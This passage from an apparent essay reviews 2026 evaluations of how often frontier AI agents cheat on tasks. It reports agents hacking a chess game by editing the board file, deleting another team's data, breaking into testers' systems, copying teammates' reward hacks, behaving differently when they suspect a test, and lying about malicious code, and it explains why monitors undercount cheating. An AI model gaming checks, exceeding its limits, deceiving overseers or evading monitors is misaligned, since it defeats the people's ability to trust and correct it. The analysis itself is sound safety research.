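In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The researchers repeated each variant of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

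| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

These results are the best evidence for the optimistic prediction. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and both Gemini 4 models in the table cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the small gaps at the top of the table could be due to chance, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for that.

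Other tests do not show the same improvement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden code without going outside set limits. Every model the institute tested sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models did not clearly do so more or less often. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

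In an older experiment, the more capable model cheated more. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs, while its successor o3 hacked it in 88%. o3 never won a game fairly, and one of its methods was to edit the file that stored the position of the pieces.

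Yet o3 did well when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* reports that o3 appeared better aligned than Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often raised more concerns. A model's behavior in one test seems to be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

Task difficulty probably explains part of this. Suppose two models are equally willing to cheat, and each cheats on half of the tasks it cannot complete honestly. If the first can complete 40% of the tasks honestly, it cheats on half of the remaining 60%, or 30% of the total. If the second can complete 90%, it cheats on only 5% of the total, a sixth as often as the first.

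This is a small-scale example of Hall's claim about earnings. But the protection disappears when a task is too hard for the model, as chess against Stockfish was for o3. When the AI Security Institute misconfigured an exercise and made it impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

Threatening a penalty also reduces cheating, as Becker would expect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time when they were given no warning about cheating, and 8.5% of the time when they were given a list of forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more with a warning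 than without one.

Hanson hoped that AIs would police each other, but experiments on teams of agents are discouraging. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, which could see what their teammates had submitted. When the record of submissions was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, the review still showed other agents how to cheat, and 34% of them did.

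### Why these comparisons cannot isolate intelligence

An ideal experiment would compare models that differ only in intelligence, but no such models exist. Developers change the training from one version to the next, often because an earlier model misbehaved. The AI Security Institute concluded that training methods, including training meant to align a model with its developers' intentions, substantially affect how often a model cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra may cheat less than Gemini 3.8 Flash because it is more capable, because OpenAI trained it differently, or for both reasons.

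Comparing models from one developer helps only a little. Google uses the name Flash for faster, cheaper models, so Gemini 3.8 Flash differs from the Gemini 4 models in more than age. Testing one model at different reasoning settings comes closest to a controlled comparison. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly less cooperative, while higher reasoning effort had mixed effects on o3-mini. These experiments isolate the effect of time spent reasoning, not of intelligence in general.

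Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In 12 of its 20 runs in the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion made little visible difference. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and more capable models are probably better at spotting tests. Some might then behave better than usual, which would make the optimistic prediction look truer than it is.

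Others might treat the whole thing as a game and behave worse. Semafor reported that during one of the institute's safety tests in 2026, a Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code, used fake accounts to urge a real software developer to include it in a project, and then lied about it. The testers had asked the model to attack computer systems, so it was partly following instructions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers were not sure when the model understood that it was acting in the real world.

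The measurements also miss undetected cheating. The AI Security Institute used another model to look for cheating and treats its results as minimum estimates. When the institute asked models about their own cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The measured rate can fall even as cheating rises if the monitor catches a smaller share of cases. Suppose a weak model cheats in 10% of runs and the monitor catches 90% of cases, so the measured rate is 9%. If a more capable model cheats in 12% of runs but the monitor catches only half of the cases, the measured rate falls to 6%.

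A model that cheats less often can also do more harm. If it cheats a tenth as often as its predecessor but each case does a hundred times as much damage, the expected harm rises tenfold. The institute made a similar point about hacking, where a single successful attack can do great damage.

Finally, none of these models had decisive power over people. Their developers could retrain them or switch them off, and most worked on tasks that somebody would check. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would probably do well in the same tests. Bad behaviour is somewhat more informative than good, because it shows that a model will deceive people who could still correct it. But some of that behaviour was careless, and a more capable machine might avoid it, either because it saw that cheating was a poor strategy or because it was waiting for a better opportunity.
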